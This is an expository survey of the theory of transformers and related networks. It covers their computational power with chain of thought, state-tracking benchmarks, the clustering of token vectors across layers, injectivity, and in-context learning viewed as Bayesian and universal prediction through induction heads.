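The general result uses a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer. The machine has a tape of cells, a head positioned at one cell, and a finite set of internal states. At each step a fixed table takes the current state and the symbol under the head, and gives a new state, a symbol to write and a direction to move. A transformer can imitate this with one generated token per step. Each token records the new state, the symbol written and the move, so the tape never exists in one place. To generate the next token, the network does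 the following:

1. **Find the head.** The head's position $h$ is the sum of all moves so far. Attention produces averages instead of sums, so after $i$ steps the network has $h/i$, and it can also compute $1/i$. Rescaling the pair $(h/i,\,1/i)$ to length one cancels the $i$ and leaves
$$\phi(h)=\frac{(h,\,1)}{\sqrt{h^2+1}}.$$
2. **Read the cell.** The dot product $\phi(h)\cdot\phi(h')$ is 1 if $h=h'$ and smaller otherwise. The network uses $\phi(h)$ as the query and the head positions at earlier steps as keys, with a small bonus for later steps. Hard attention then picks the last step at which the head was in this cell, and its value is the symbol written there. If there was no such step, the cell still holds its original content.
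3. **Look up the rule.** The feed-forward layer stores the machine's table and finds the entry for this state and symbol.
4. **Write the token.** The output becomes part of the context, and the process repeats.

Suppose the head starts at cell 1 and the first three tokens record moves right, right and left. The moves add up to one cell to the right, so the head is at cell 2. It was last there in step 2, so the cell holds whatever the head wrote in that step.

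The second stage is an induction head, an attention circuit that finds an earlier match and retrieves what went with it. It needs precise arithmetic, since the dot product for cells 100 and 101 falls short of 1 by only about five billionths. The number of bits therefore has to grow with the length of the run, but only logarithmically for runs of polynomial length, because the tape is spread over many tokens. An older construction for recurrent networks stored the whole tape in one number, whose precision had to grow in proportion to the running time.

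What a model gains depends on how many tokens it may generate. For log-precision transformers reading $n$ tokens, the results that Barcelo and colleagues and Kolaitis and Sengupta give are:

| Intermediate tokens | Problems solvable |
|---|---|
| None | Within TC0 |
| About log n | Still within TC0 |
| About n | Include NC1-complete problems such as the five cups; all solvable in quadratic time |
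| Any power of n | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The second row holds because a short chain has few possible versions. Ten tokens with two options each can form only 1,024 chains. A circuit can examine all of them at once, check whether the transformer would have generated each token after the ones before it, and take the answer from the one chain that passes. A thousand tokens with two options each can form $2^{1000}$ chains, which is too many to check this way.

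One direction of the last row follows from the simulation. The other holds because a polynomial number of passes through the network takes polynomial time. Nobody has proved that P is larger than TC0, so we can't conclude from these classes alone that any problem in P needs a chain of thought. The classes also don't determine the shortest chain that a particular problem needs. Researchers have proved lower bounds on chain length for hard attention, but Barcelo and colleagues list the general question as open.

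### Whether one transformer can run any program

Kolaitis and Sengupta report that softmax transformers with log precision and unlimited chains of thought can simulate any Turing machine. Qiao and colleagues argue that no single transformer can, but they start from different assumptions. Kolaitis and Sengupta let the number of bits of precision grow with the length of the sequence. Qiao and colleagues either keep that number fixed or allow exact real numbers but require the winning token's score to lead by a set margin.

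With fixed precision, rotary position encodings start to repeat at some length, and small attention weights round to zero. Qiao and colleagues prove that, even with a chain of thought, a fixed-precision transformer cannot get every answer right in a family like 1+1, 1+1+1, 1+1+1+1 and so on, where every sum is different. The sensitivity bound gives a similar result for exact arithmetic with a margin, because changing one digit of a sum changes the answer but, once the sum is long enough, moves the scores by less than the margin.

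A fixed-precision transformer provably becomes Turing complete when it is part of an agent with an external memory and simple tools. A program can store a long record outside the context and pass the transformer one manageable piece at a time.

### Padding and looping

Chain of thought is slow because each token can be computed only after the one before it. Padding instead adds blank tokens to the input, which gives the network more positions to compute with in parallel but no more depth. With polynomially many blank tokens, softmax transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC0.

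Looping adds depth by running the same layers repeatedly. A looped transformer can track the cups by the pairwise method, so 1,000 swaps take about 10 rounds instead of 1,000 generated tokens. Barcelo and colleagues report that a transformer with polynomial padding and a number of loops that grows as a power of $\log n$ can solve every problem in NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. Chain of thought extends this to all of P, but gives up the parallelism that made transformers practical to train and run.

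### Recurrent networks that track state

A recurrent network updates a state of fixed size at each token, which suits the cups well. Older designs apply a nonlinear function at every step, so a computer has to process the tokens one after another. Linear recurrent networks, also called state-space models, drop that function:

$$h_{t+1}=A_th_t+Bx_t.$$

Applying the update $(A_1,b_1)$ and then $(A_2,b_2)$ is the same as applying the single update $(A_2A_1,\;A_2b_1+b_2)$. A computer can therefore combine the updates in pairs, as it can with the rearrangements of cups.

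Popular versions lose the advantage because they restrict the matrices. S4 uses the same matrix at every step. Mamba uses diagonal matrices, so its update reduces to multiplying ordinary numbers, whose order makes no difference. Both stay within TC0. A design with a separate full matrix for each token can track any system with finitely many states, but each matrix has $d^2$ entries instead of the $d$ in a diagonal one. This design has the same form as the recurrent network that is equivalent to low logit rank.

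Gated DeltaNet, a newer design, is a compromise. Leaving out a factor that lets old content fade, its state is a matrix $S$ that changes by

$$S_t=(I-\beta\,kk^\top)\,S_{t-1}+\beta\,k\,v^\top,$$

where $k$ is a key of length one, $v$ is a value and $\beta$ sets the strength of the change. If $k$ selects the first row and $\beta=1$, the update erases that row and writes $v$ in its place. If $\beta=2$, $k=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ and $v=0$, then

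$$I-2kk^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which swaps the two rows. The usual version restricts $\beta$ to at most 1, so it can overwrite but cannot make this swap. Allowing $\beta$ up to 2 gives the matrix negative eigenvalues, and one fixed-precision network can then track any number of swaps.

All these networks are weak at exact recall because their state, unlike a transformer's memory, does not grow with the context. For example, copying 10,000 random tokens at 16.6 bits each requires a state of at least 166,000 bits. These networks therefore cannot reproduce arbitrary tokens from an arbitrarily long past, form induction heads that work at every distance, or run the Turing-machine construction. Hybrid models compensate by mixing attention layers with recurrent ones.

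### StateBench

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tests these distinctions with problems about variables in a program. It sorts them into four levels, by the kind of assignment:

| Level | Example | A design proved able to handle it at any length |
|---|---|---|
| Write once | let x = 4 | Softmax transformer, fixed precision |
| Overwrite | x = 4, later x = 2 | Gated DeltaNet, β at most 1 |
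| Update from own value | x = x + 5, wrapping round at a maximum | Transformer with average hard attention, log precision |
| Swap | x and y exchange values | Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 |

If TC0 and NC1 differ, a log-precision transformer cannot go beyond the third level in one pass. It is unknown whether softmax attention can reach that level.

The benchmark, StateBench, derives all four versions of a problem from one original, keeping the variables and the positions of the assignments the same. The researchers first trained small models of 275 million weights on these problems, with 8 to 256 assignments each, and tested them on problems with up to 64,000. Gated DeltaNet was perfect on the first three levels at every length. Transformers learned to write once and to overwrite, but they lost accuracy on longer problems. Those without position encodings did so as soon as problems exceeded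 the training length, and those with rotary encodings did so after roughly ten times that length.

The transformers did not fully learn the swap task even at the training lengths, but both versions of Gated DeltaNet did. The version with β up to 2 kept working on problems up to about ten times as long, while the restricted version failed as soon as the problems got longer.

The restricted Gated DeltaNet succeeded on the third level, although an earlier theorem had ruled out tasks as simple as parity for networks of this type. That theorem assumed exact arithmetic. The new paper constructs a network that uses rounding to distinguish odd lengths from even ones, so limited precision can add abilities as well as remove them.

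Models trained on ordinary text did worse. The test offered five possible final states and took each model's best result from six ways of writing the same problem. On overwriting, two Olmo 3 models with 7 billion weights each, a transformer and a hybrid, reached only about 90% accuracy. On swaps, every model scored at chance at every length. The hybrid has recurrent layers that can express swaps, so its failure comes from what it learned rather than from a limit of its architecture.

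Four commercial models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) also had to write out the final state. All four did well on writing once and overwriting, but on the two harder levels they fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input. A model could in principle solve these problems with a long enough chain of thought, so the circuit bounds do not explain this failure either. Small errors may be enough to explain it, since a model that gets each update wrong one time in 10,000 has only a 37% chance of completing 10,000 updates without a mistake.

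### Finite models and ordinary text

A fair objection is that theorems about unlimited lengths and worst cases have little bearing on real models. Every deployed model has a maximum context, and a large enough lookup table can solve any problem on inputs of bounded length. The distinction between TC0 and NC1 exists only as the input length $n$ grows without limit.

The numbers support this objection. A million swaps take 20 rounds of the pairwise method, and many language models have more than 20 layers. If one layer can do one round, such a model has enough depth to track five cups over its whole context. The sensitivity bound is even less restrictive in deep networks. For 12 layers and $C=1$, it does not fall below 1 until the context reaches about $5\times10^{17}$ tokens. The true constant could be much smaller or larger, but the formula does not give a practical context limit.

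Ordinary text also seldom contains thousands of swaps in a row, so failing on them would add little to the average training loss. Code may be an exception. The StateBench paper takes programs from CruxEval, a test of code understanding, and counts the steps at which changing a variable could alter the final output. Many programs had very few such steps, but many others had a great many, as do problems in the two harder levels of StateBench. This suggests that hard state tracking matters in practice, but the measure is indirect, because a program that adds up a long list is just as sensitive and needs only counting.

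The theorems are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting where a given model will fail. For example, they correctly implied that negative eigenvalues would help with swaps. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that a central challenge is to connect such worst-case results to the behaviour of trained models. The counting language C-RASP is one candidate for making that connection, but it cannot express some problems that require nothing harder than overwriting.

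## How token vectors move through the layers

*A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) models a transformer as a physical system in which each layer is a step in time and each token's vector is a particle on a sphere. Attention pulls the particles towards one another, and the paper's main result is that they eventually merge.

### Particles on a sphere

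Through residual connections, each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If the additions are small, a deep stack of layers approximates continuous motion. Let $x_i(t)$ be the vector of token $i$ at depth $t$, scaled to length one. In the simplest version of the model, its velocity is

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=P_{x_i}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_{ij}\,x_j\Big),\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{b\,x_i\cdot x_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}e^{b\,x_i\cdot x_k}}.$$

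The dot product $x_i\cdot x_j$ is the cosine of the angle between two tokens, and $w_{ij}$ is the softmax weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. The number $b$ sets how sharp attention is. At $b=0$ every token gets equal weight, while a large $b$ concentrates the weight on the nearest tokens, including token $i$ itself. The projection $P_xy=y-(x\cdot y)x$ stands in for layer normalisation. It removes the part of the pull that points along $x$, so a token's vector can change direction but not length.

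The general equation has query, key and value matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, with $b\,(Qx_i)\cdot(Kx_j)$ in the exponent and $Vx_j$ in the sum. The simplest version sets all three matrices to the identity, so each token attends most to tokens whose vectors point in a similar direction to its own, and moves towards them.

### Two tokens

Suppose two tokens are separated by an angle $\varphi$, and each gives the other weight $w$. The pull of a token on itself has no effect, because the projection removes it. The pull towards the other token has length $w\sin\varphi$ after projection. Both tokens move, so

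$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt}=-2w\sin\varphi,\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+e^{b(1-\cos\varphi)}}.$$

Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so 90° is a natural starting point.

| Sharpness $b$ | Weight $w$ at 90° | Time for the angle to shrink from 90° to 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 18 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 1,130 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 12 million |

If one layer counted as one unit of time, two tokens with $b=10$ would need over a thousand layers to move close together. Nearly all of that time passes at the start, when the tokens barely attend to each other. Once they are close, $w$ approaches one half and the angle between them halves every 0.69 units of time, whatever the value of $b$.

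A crowd merges faster. If $n$ tokens start at right angles to one another, symmetry keeps all the angles equal, and their common cosine $\rho$ follows

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt}=\frac{2e^{b\rho}(1-\rho)\big((n-1)\rho+1\big)}{e^{b}+(n-1)e^{b\rho}}.$$

With $b=10$, a thousand tokens take about 52 units to get from 90° to 10°. Each token gives every other token only a tiny weight, but the 999 weights add up, and the other tokens pull it in increasingly similar directions as they all gather.

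### When all tokens merge

With identity matrices and at least three dimensions, all tokens converge to a single point for every $b\ge0$ and almost every starting arrangement. The proof uses the energy $\sum_{i,j}e^{b\,x_i\cdot x_j}$, which is highest when all tokens coincide. The tokens always move in a way that increases this energy, and they approach a stationary arrangement. Every stationary arrangement other than a single cluster is unstable, so the set of starting arrangements that lead to one has zero volume. On a circle, the first proofs covered only small and very large $b$, but *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) reports that later work proved the remaining cases.

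If $V$ is the identity and the tokens all start in one hemisphere, they merge exponentially fast for any $Q$ and $K$. Random tokens always share a hemisphere when the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are tokens. However, the guaranteed rate of merging is exponentially small in $b$.

Geshkovski and colleagues also prove that random tokens in enough dimensions follow the formula for $\rho$. The theorem guarantees this with probability at least $1-2n^2d^{-1/64}$ for $n$ tokens in $d$ dimensions. Even for two tokens, this bound is positive only if $d$ exceeds $10^{57}$. In simulations with 32 tokens, the formula already worked well at 1,024 dimensions, far fewer than the theorem requires.

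### Clusters that last

When $b$ is large, nearby tokens merge quickly while distant groups hardly affect one another. In simulations on a circle, tokens paused in two clusters for $b=4$ and in three for $b=9$. In 2023 Geshkovski and colleagues listed explaining these pauses as an open problem.

Rigollet describes later results for tokens that start in well-separated groups. Each group tightens in a time proportional to $b$, then stays almost still for a time that grows exponentially with $b$. After that, the groups merge in pairs, nearest first. With $b=20$, for instance, a token gives 22,000 times as much weight to a token 60° away as to one 90° away. Real networks have limited depth, so the temporary clusters are probably more relevant to them than the final merger.

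The speed also depends on where the network normalises its vectors. The equation above puts each vector back on the sphere after every update. Most current models normalise only the input to attention, so the vectors in the residual stream can grow, and the longer a vector is, the less each addition turns it. Doubling the depth then only halves a small angle. Rigollet offers this to explain why such models make better use of many layers.

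Long contexts have the opposite effect. As in the sensitivity results, a token keeps half of its attention on itself only if its own score exceeds the others by about $\ln n$. When all pairs of tokens have cosine $\rho$, the difference in scores is $b(1-\rho)$, so the threshold is $b=\ln n/(1-\rho)$. If $b$ grows more slowly than this, the attention outputs of all tokens approach the same average. If it grows faster, each token attends almost only to itself. Several long-context systems, including Qwen, multiply their scores by a factor that grows like $\log n$.

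### With a causal mask

*Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2024) adds the causal mask that language models use and shows that the order of the tokens then matters. If $V$ is the identity, the first token never moves, and each later token moves towards the tokens before it. For any $Q$ and $K$ and almost all starting positions, all the tokens converge to the first token's position.

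Temporary clusters appear here too. In one simulation, 200 tokens on a circle with $b=64$ formed seven clusters by time 150 and had hardly moved by time 500. The clusters tend to form around tokens that start far from all earlier tokens. Karagodin and colleagues proved that such tokens stay nearly still for a long time, but did not prove that they attract the other tokens before drifting themselves.

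For other value matrices, each token also moves towards the direction $\xi$ that $V$ stretches the most. Karagodin and colleagues conjectured that if $V$ has distinct positive eigenvalues, every token ends at $\xi$ or $-\xi$, regardless of $Q$ and $K$. In *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) proved part of this conjecture for symmetric value matrices and a restricted form of $Q^\top K$. Their proof allows the weights to change from layer to layer, but they think trained models are unlikely to meet its assumptions exactly.

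The conjecture is false in general. *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (2026) gives a counterexample in which $V$ stretches one axis by a factor of 8 and the other by a factor of 3. The first token is at $\xi$ and the second is more than 90° away. The second token's own value pulls it towards $-\xi$, while the first token pulls it back towards $\xi$. At 135°, for example, the pulls cancel if the second token gives the first about 31% of its attention. With suitable $Q$ and $K$, a small push in either direction changes the attention weights so that the second token returns to its balance point. *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (2026) finds that under more general weights the tokens may keep moving in recurring patterns and never settle.

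### Rank collapse

An older result concerns attention on its own, without residual connections or feed-forward layers. If we stack the token vectors as rows of a table, the table has rank 1 when all the rows are the same. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, measured the distance $r_\ell$ between the table after layer $\ell$ and the nearest table with identical rows. They proved that

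$$r_{\ell+1}\le c\,r_\ell^{\,3},$$

where $c$ depends on the size of the weights and the number of heads. The cube arises because differences between attention scores come from a product of query differences and key differences, and these scores then multiply differences between values. With $c=1$ and a starting distance of 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than $10^{-8}$ after three. It guarantees collapse only if the starting distance is small enough, though Dong and colleagues observed collapse well beyond that range.

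Residual connections counteract this collapse by carrying the original vectors past every attention layer. Dong and colleagues showed that, with these connections, there are infinitely many settings of the weights for which the differences between token vectors never shrink, however deep the network, but this does not rule out collapse for other settings. In the particle model, tokens still merge despite a residual connection, though much more slowly. Feed-forward layers also help by enlarging small differences.

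*Force without transmission* (2026) drove small trained language models with 12 and 24 layers into rank collapse to test ways of reversing it, so the standard architecture does not fully prevent collapse. Some merging may even be useful, since averaging can remove noise as well as information, a distinction that *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) takes from earlier work.

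### Measurements on trained models

Geshkovski and colleagues passed a Wikipedia paragraph through ALBERT XLarge v2, a trained transformer with 24 layers. The cosines between the token vectors moved towards 1 with depth, and got closer to 1 when the researchers ran 48 layers. The result comes from only one paragraph, and ALBERT is a favourable case for the theory because it uses the same weights in every layer and has no causal mask.

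*OrthoRank* (2025) examined Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, which have causal masks. Beyond a certain layer, the direction of the first token's vector barely changed, while the other tokens' vectors gradually aligned with it. The causal theorem predicts the same pattern when the value matrix $V$ is the identity. But the value matrices in these models are not the identity, so the agreement may have another cause.

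### Why different texts keep different vectors

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that the merging of tokens almost never completely erases the differences between texts. In a standard decoder with random initial weights, trained for any finite number of gradient-descent steps, two different texts give different vectors at the last token with probability one.

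The argument has three steps:

1. For any two texts, the squared distance between their final vectors is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume.
2. It is not zero everywhere, because one can choose weights that separate the two texts. For example, an attention head can copy the first token on which they differ. Random initial weights therefore separate them with probability one.
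3. A gradient step can stretch and bend the space of weights but cannot squeeze a region with volume into a set with none, so training preserves the property.

The result covers all texts up to the maximum length together because there are only finitely many of them. It assumes that the inputs are real tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that attention, normalisation and feed-forward layers can each map different arbitrary vectors to the same output.

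In each of several models, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical. They also wrote a program that recovers a text from its vectors by trying candidate tokens at each position until the vector matches. It recovered 100 texts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without error, but it needs the vectors at every position, not only the last.

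These results are compatible with clustering. The token vectors within one text could move close together around a point that depends on the text, so the last-token vectors of different texts could still differ, as injectivity requires.

In the infinite-depth limit of the causal model with $V$ equal to the identity, all texts with the same first token would end at the same vector. At any finite depth, however, one can recover the starting vectors by running the differential equation backwards. In the two-token example with $b=0$, an angle that starts at 90° shrinks to about $3\times10^{-21}$ radians after 48 units of time, which is not zero, but ordinary computer arithmetic would round it away.

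Rounding also limits the injectivity theorem, which assumes exact numbers. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers in its final vector, or 65,536 bits in 16-bit arithmetic. Its vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each token takes up to 17 bits to specify. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more possible texts than possible vectors, so some texts must share a vector.

For the texts in the experiment, the vectors were not close to colliding. The smallest distance between any two in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end. This increase does not show that the directions moved apart, because the vectors may have grown longer. Distinct vectors also do not show that the model uses all the information in them. A belief state, by contrast, is identical for texts that warrant the same predictions.

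### What the particle model leaves out

Most of the theorems replace the trained matrices with the identity matrix and omit feed-forward layers and multiple heads. Without trained weights, the simplified model cannot explain how the information that "keys" is plural reaches "cabinet". It also has no loss function, and the same equation describes good and bad predictors. Geshkovski and colleagues call it a toy model and say that analyzing the missing parts remains an open problem.

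They do claim that it captures the large-scale tendency of token vectors to become alike. They also suggest that clustering reflects a small number of likely next tokens. That suggestion is weak for language models, because they compute the next-token probabilities from the last position's vector, not from the spread of all the vectors.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the theory also explains why the value matrix matters so much when developers adapt a model to a new task. They cite an experiment on GPT-3 in which adjusting only the value matrices gave 73.0% accuracy on a database-query task, compared with 70.4% when only the query matrices were adjusted. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, both gave 91.0%. Any account in which values carry information between tokens would fit these figures equally well.

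The effects of normalisation and context length are better supported, because they depend less on what the weights have learned. Researchers have also begun to study more realistic networks. Karagodin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cowsik and colleagues that includes feed-forward layers and accurately predicts the final arrangement of the tokens. The study relies on approximations and deals with untrained networks, whose weights are random.

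## How a model infers the pattern of the text in front of it

In-context learning is improvement in prediction that comes from the context alone, while the model's weights stay fixed. Riechers and colleagues argue that some of this improvement follows from the training objective. The conditional entropy $H_n$ falls as the context grows, so a model whose loss stays close to $H_n$ at every position must predict better later in a text. Their argument does not explain how a model does this.

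### Averaging over candidate sources

Suppose that a text can come from many different sources, and that source $\nu$ has prior probability $w_\nu$. A predictor that has the full list of sources and priors, but doesn't know which source produced the text, does best by averaging their predictions:

$$\xi(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t})=\sum_\nu \Pr(\nu\mid x_{\le t})\;\nu(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t}),\qquad \Pr(\nu\mid x_{\le t})\propto w_\nu\,\nu(x_{\le t}).$$

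Each source's weight is its posterior probability, which grows when the source predicts the context well. A belief state follows the same rule, but it assigns probabilities to the possible hidden states of one known source.

Next-token training pushes a model towards this average. Li and Teng (2026) note in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that training fits the model to the mixture $\xi$ if each training text comes from a source drawn at random according to the priors.

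Not knowing the source adds little to the mixture's total loss. The mixture gives any text at least $w_\mu$ times the probability that the true source $\mu$ gives it, so its total loss is at most $\log_2(1/w_\mu)$ bits higher than the loss from predicting with $\mu$ itself. With a thousand equally likely sources, the difference is at most 10 bits, even over a million tokens.

For a small example, take a symbol that has appeared three times, followed twice by 1 and once by 0. The raw frequency of 1 is $2/3\approx0.667$. An ideal prediction also needs a prior over the unknown probability of 1. A common choice is a Dirichlet prior of one half per symbol, under which the average works out as if each symbol had already occurred half a time:

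$$\frac{2+\frac12}{3+1}=0.625.$$

| Prior | Probability of 1 after 1, 1, 0 | Probability of 1 after a single 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw frequency) | 0.667 | 1 |
| Dirichlet, one half per symbol | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| Dirichlet, one per symbol | 0.6 | 0.667 |
| The probability is either 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Using raw frequencies as predictions is risky early in a sequence. After a single 1, the predicted probability of a 0 is zero, so the loss is infinite if a 0 comes next.

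Transformers can learn such priors from data. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained one small transformer on coins whose probability of 1 was either 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with any probability between 0 and 1. They tested both on coins of 0.2 and 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the transformer trained on two kinds of coin used 2.293 fewer bits than the other, close to the 2.290-bit difference between the corresponding ideal predictors.

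### Universal prediction

Nobody can list the sources of real text or their priors. Universal prediction studies predictors that do almost as well as the best member of some very large class, even when the best member isn't known in advance. It provides two predictors to compare in-context learning against, one practical and one that no computer can run.

The practical one is context-tree weighting. It covers Markov chains whose memory varies in length, which *Context-tree weighting and Bayesian Context Trees* (2022) represents as trees. In one such chain, the next symbol might depend only on the last symbol if that was 0, but on the last two if the last was 1. The tree then has three leaves, for contexts ending in 0, 01 and 11, and each leaf has its own next-symbol probabilities. For two symbols and a memory of at most five, there are 458,330 possible trees. Context-tree weighting averages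 over all of them without listing them. Let $K_s$ be the probability that the one-half rule above assigns to all the symbols that followed context $s$. Then

$$P_s=\tfrac12K_s+\tfrac12P_{0s}P_{1s},$$

where $0s$ and $1s$ are the contexts one symbol longer, and $P_s=K_s$ at the maximum depth. The two halves are the prior probabilities that the tree stops at $s$ or splits further. At the root, $P$ is the probability of the whole sequence.

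Ray Solomonoff proposed the other yardstick in 1964. It averages over every computer program:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ starts with }x}2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $U$ is a universal computer and $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. A program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of its weight, so the average favours simple explanations. If any computable source $\mu$ generates the data, the squared errors of the predictions add up to at most $K(\mu)\ln2$ over an infinite sequence, where $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\mu$.

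No algorithm can compute $M$, because there are infinitely many programs and no general test can identify the ones that run forever without printing anything more. In practice, one has to limit the length and running time of the programs.

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tested how close neural networks come to these benchmarks. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older recurrent design, on sequences from random context trees. The largest networks of both types matched context-tree weighting on sequences of 256 symbols. The researchers also trained networks on the output of random programs with limits on length and running time. Large transformers did better on other prediction tasks after this training, which suggests they had learned reusable patterns.

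The context-tree result is strong because the researchers could compute the ideal answer and compare the networks' predictions with it. Nobody can do this with $M$, and these networks learned from artificial data, so the idea that language models approximate Solomonoff's average is mostly an analogy. *LLM in context learning as approximating Solomonoff*, a LessWrong post, objects that Solomonoff's average is designed for the output of random programs, while a language model is designed for text on the internet. One could reduce this mismatch by choosing a universal computer on which ordinary text has short programs, but according to the post, this is a stretch.

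Even a good approximation can lose the guarantees. Li and Teng consider a model whose expected loss over whole sequences is only $\eta$ bits above the ideal. The extra squared error, averaged over sources, is at most proportional to $\eta$, but on a single source $\mu$ it can be as large as $\eta/w_\mu$, up to a constant. For example, suppose an opening has probability one in a million under the mixture but always occurs under $\mu$. Suppose also that the model matches the ideal except after this opening, where it guesses fifty-fifty for the next 10,000 binary symbols. This adds at most 0.01 bits to the average loss, but if $\mu$ is completely predictable, the model loses 10,000 bits on it.

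This is a worst case. The proof does not show that trained networks fail in this way, only that a low average loss cannot rule it out. Li and Teng also prove that if no source in a new mix has more than $C$ times its training weight, the total error grows at most like $\log C+C\eta$. This supports adding training data for rare sources that matter.

Classical universal prediction has no training phase, so it doesn't quite describe a model that learns from a large corpus and then predicts a new text. *Universal Prediction in the Age of Large Language Models* (Bondaschi, 2026) extends the theory to cover both stages. It also reports the surprising result that single-layer transformers struggle even when all the data come from one fixed Markov source, partly because of how their weights are initialized.

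### The induction head

To predict from counts, a transformer has to find earlier occurrences of the current token and see what followed them. An induction head does this with two layers of attention. Suppose a text mentions "Dr Okafor", and later the token "Dr" appears again:

1. In the first layer, a head at every position attends to the previous position and copies that token into the residual stream. The vector at "Okafor" now also contains the information that the token before it was "Dr".
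2. In the second layer, a head at the new "Dr" uses the current token as its query. The key at "Okafor" matches, because it contains the copied "Dr". The value passes on "Okafor" and raises its logit.

The circuit needs two layers because the key at "Okafor" must already contain information from its neighbour. If there are several matches, the head averages what followed them. If two of three matches were followed by 1, the average is 0.667, the raw frequency of 1.

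Raw frequencies work badly for longer contexts, since an exact match of several tokens is rare. The designers of n-gram models solved this decades ago by smoothing, which means mixing in counts from shorter contexts and adding small artificial counts. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, prove that an induction head can do both. For chains with a memory of $k$ tokens, they construct a two-layer circuit that gives token $m$ the probability

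$$\hat p(m)=\frac{e^{\kappa}/|V|+\sum_{j:\,x_j=m}e^{\beta c_j}}{e^{\kappa}+\sum_{j}e^{\beta c_j}}.$$

The count $c_j$ is how many of the $k$ tokens before position $j$ match the current context, compared place by place. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly attention favours close matches, and the general version has a separate $\beta$ for each place. The $\kappa$ terms come from a special token at the start of the text and disappear without it.

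Suppose $k=2$ and $e^\beta=10$, with no start token. An exact match then has weight 100, a match in one place 10 and no match 1. If the text contains one exact match, followed by 1, ten partial matches, of which four were followed by 1, and twenty non-matches, of which ten were, the circuit gives 1 a probability of

$$\frac{100+4\times10+10}{100+10\times10+20}\approx0.68.$$

Counting exact matches alone would give 1. As $\beta$ grows, the circuit approaches this plain counting.

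The start token adds artificial counts because it receives the same attention whatever the text contains and supports every token equally. In the earlier example with three occurrences, if the start token gets as much attention as one exact match, it adds half a count to each of the two symbols. This gives a probability of 0.625, the same as the Dirichlet answer.

D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on chains with five symbols and a memory of two. In one set of chains, the probabilities after different contexts were unrelated, so artificial counts were ideal. Transformers with a start token came close to the ideal predictor, and they attended to exact matches and the start token. Transformers without a start token also came close, but they spread their attention over partial matches. In another set, contexts with the same last token tended to have similar continuations.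 The transformers beat every fixed artificial count on these chains and gave more weight to a match on the most recent token than on the older one. A hand-built circuit with two trainable numbers did as well as the fully trained networks. The predictions and the attention patterns both agree with the formula, which is good evidence for the mechanism.

### Memorising sources or estimating them

In those experiments, every training sequence came from a new chain. If the same chains come up repeatedly, a network can instead memorise them and use the context only to work out which one it is reading. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on a fixed set of Markov chains with ten symbols and found four algorithms:

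| Algorithm | What it takes from the context | What it predicts with |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising, single symbols | How often each symbol occurs | Those frequencies, whatever the current symbol |
| Generalising, pairs | How often each symbol followed the current one | Those frequencies |
| Memorising, single symbols | Which training chain fits the symbol frequencies | That chain's stored transition probabilities |
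| Memorising, pairs | Which training chain fits the pair frequencies | That chain's stored transition probabilities |

Memorising needs less context, since recognising a known chain takes fewer symbols than estimating all the probabilities of a new one. But memorising fails on chains outside the training set.

The number of training chains determined which algorithms appeared. Every network began by using single-symbol frequencies.

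| Training chains | What the network did next |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Memorised, first with single symbols and then gradually with pairs |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Generalised with pairs, and later switched to memorising |
| More than about 7,000 | Generalised with pairs and continued to do so |

Gibson and colleagues estimated the upper threshold by measuring how long networks generalised before they began to memorise, then extrapolating to the point where this time would become infinite. A different extrapolation put the threshold at about 5,000.

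The network uses an induction head to generalise from pairs and a different circuit to memorise. In the memorising circuit, attention and a feed-forward layer first turn each neighbouring pair of symbols into a vector. The second attention layer averages these vectors into a "task vector" that identifies the chain, and the last feed-forward layer combines it with the current symbol to predict the next. When Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from a sequence from chain B and inserted it while the network read one from chain A, the network predicted the next symbol using B's probabilities. The network therefore uses this vector to predict, which a probe alone could not have shown.

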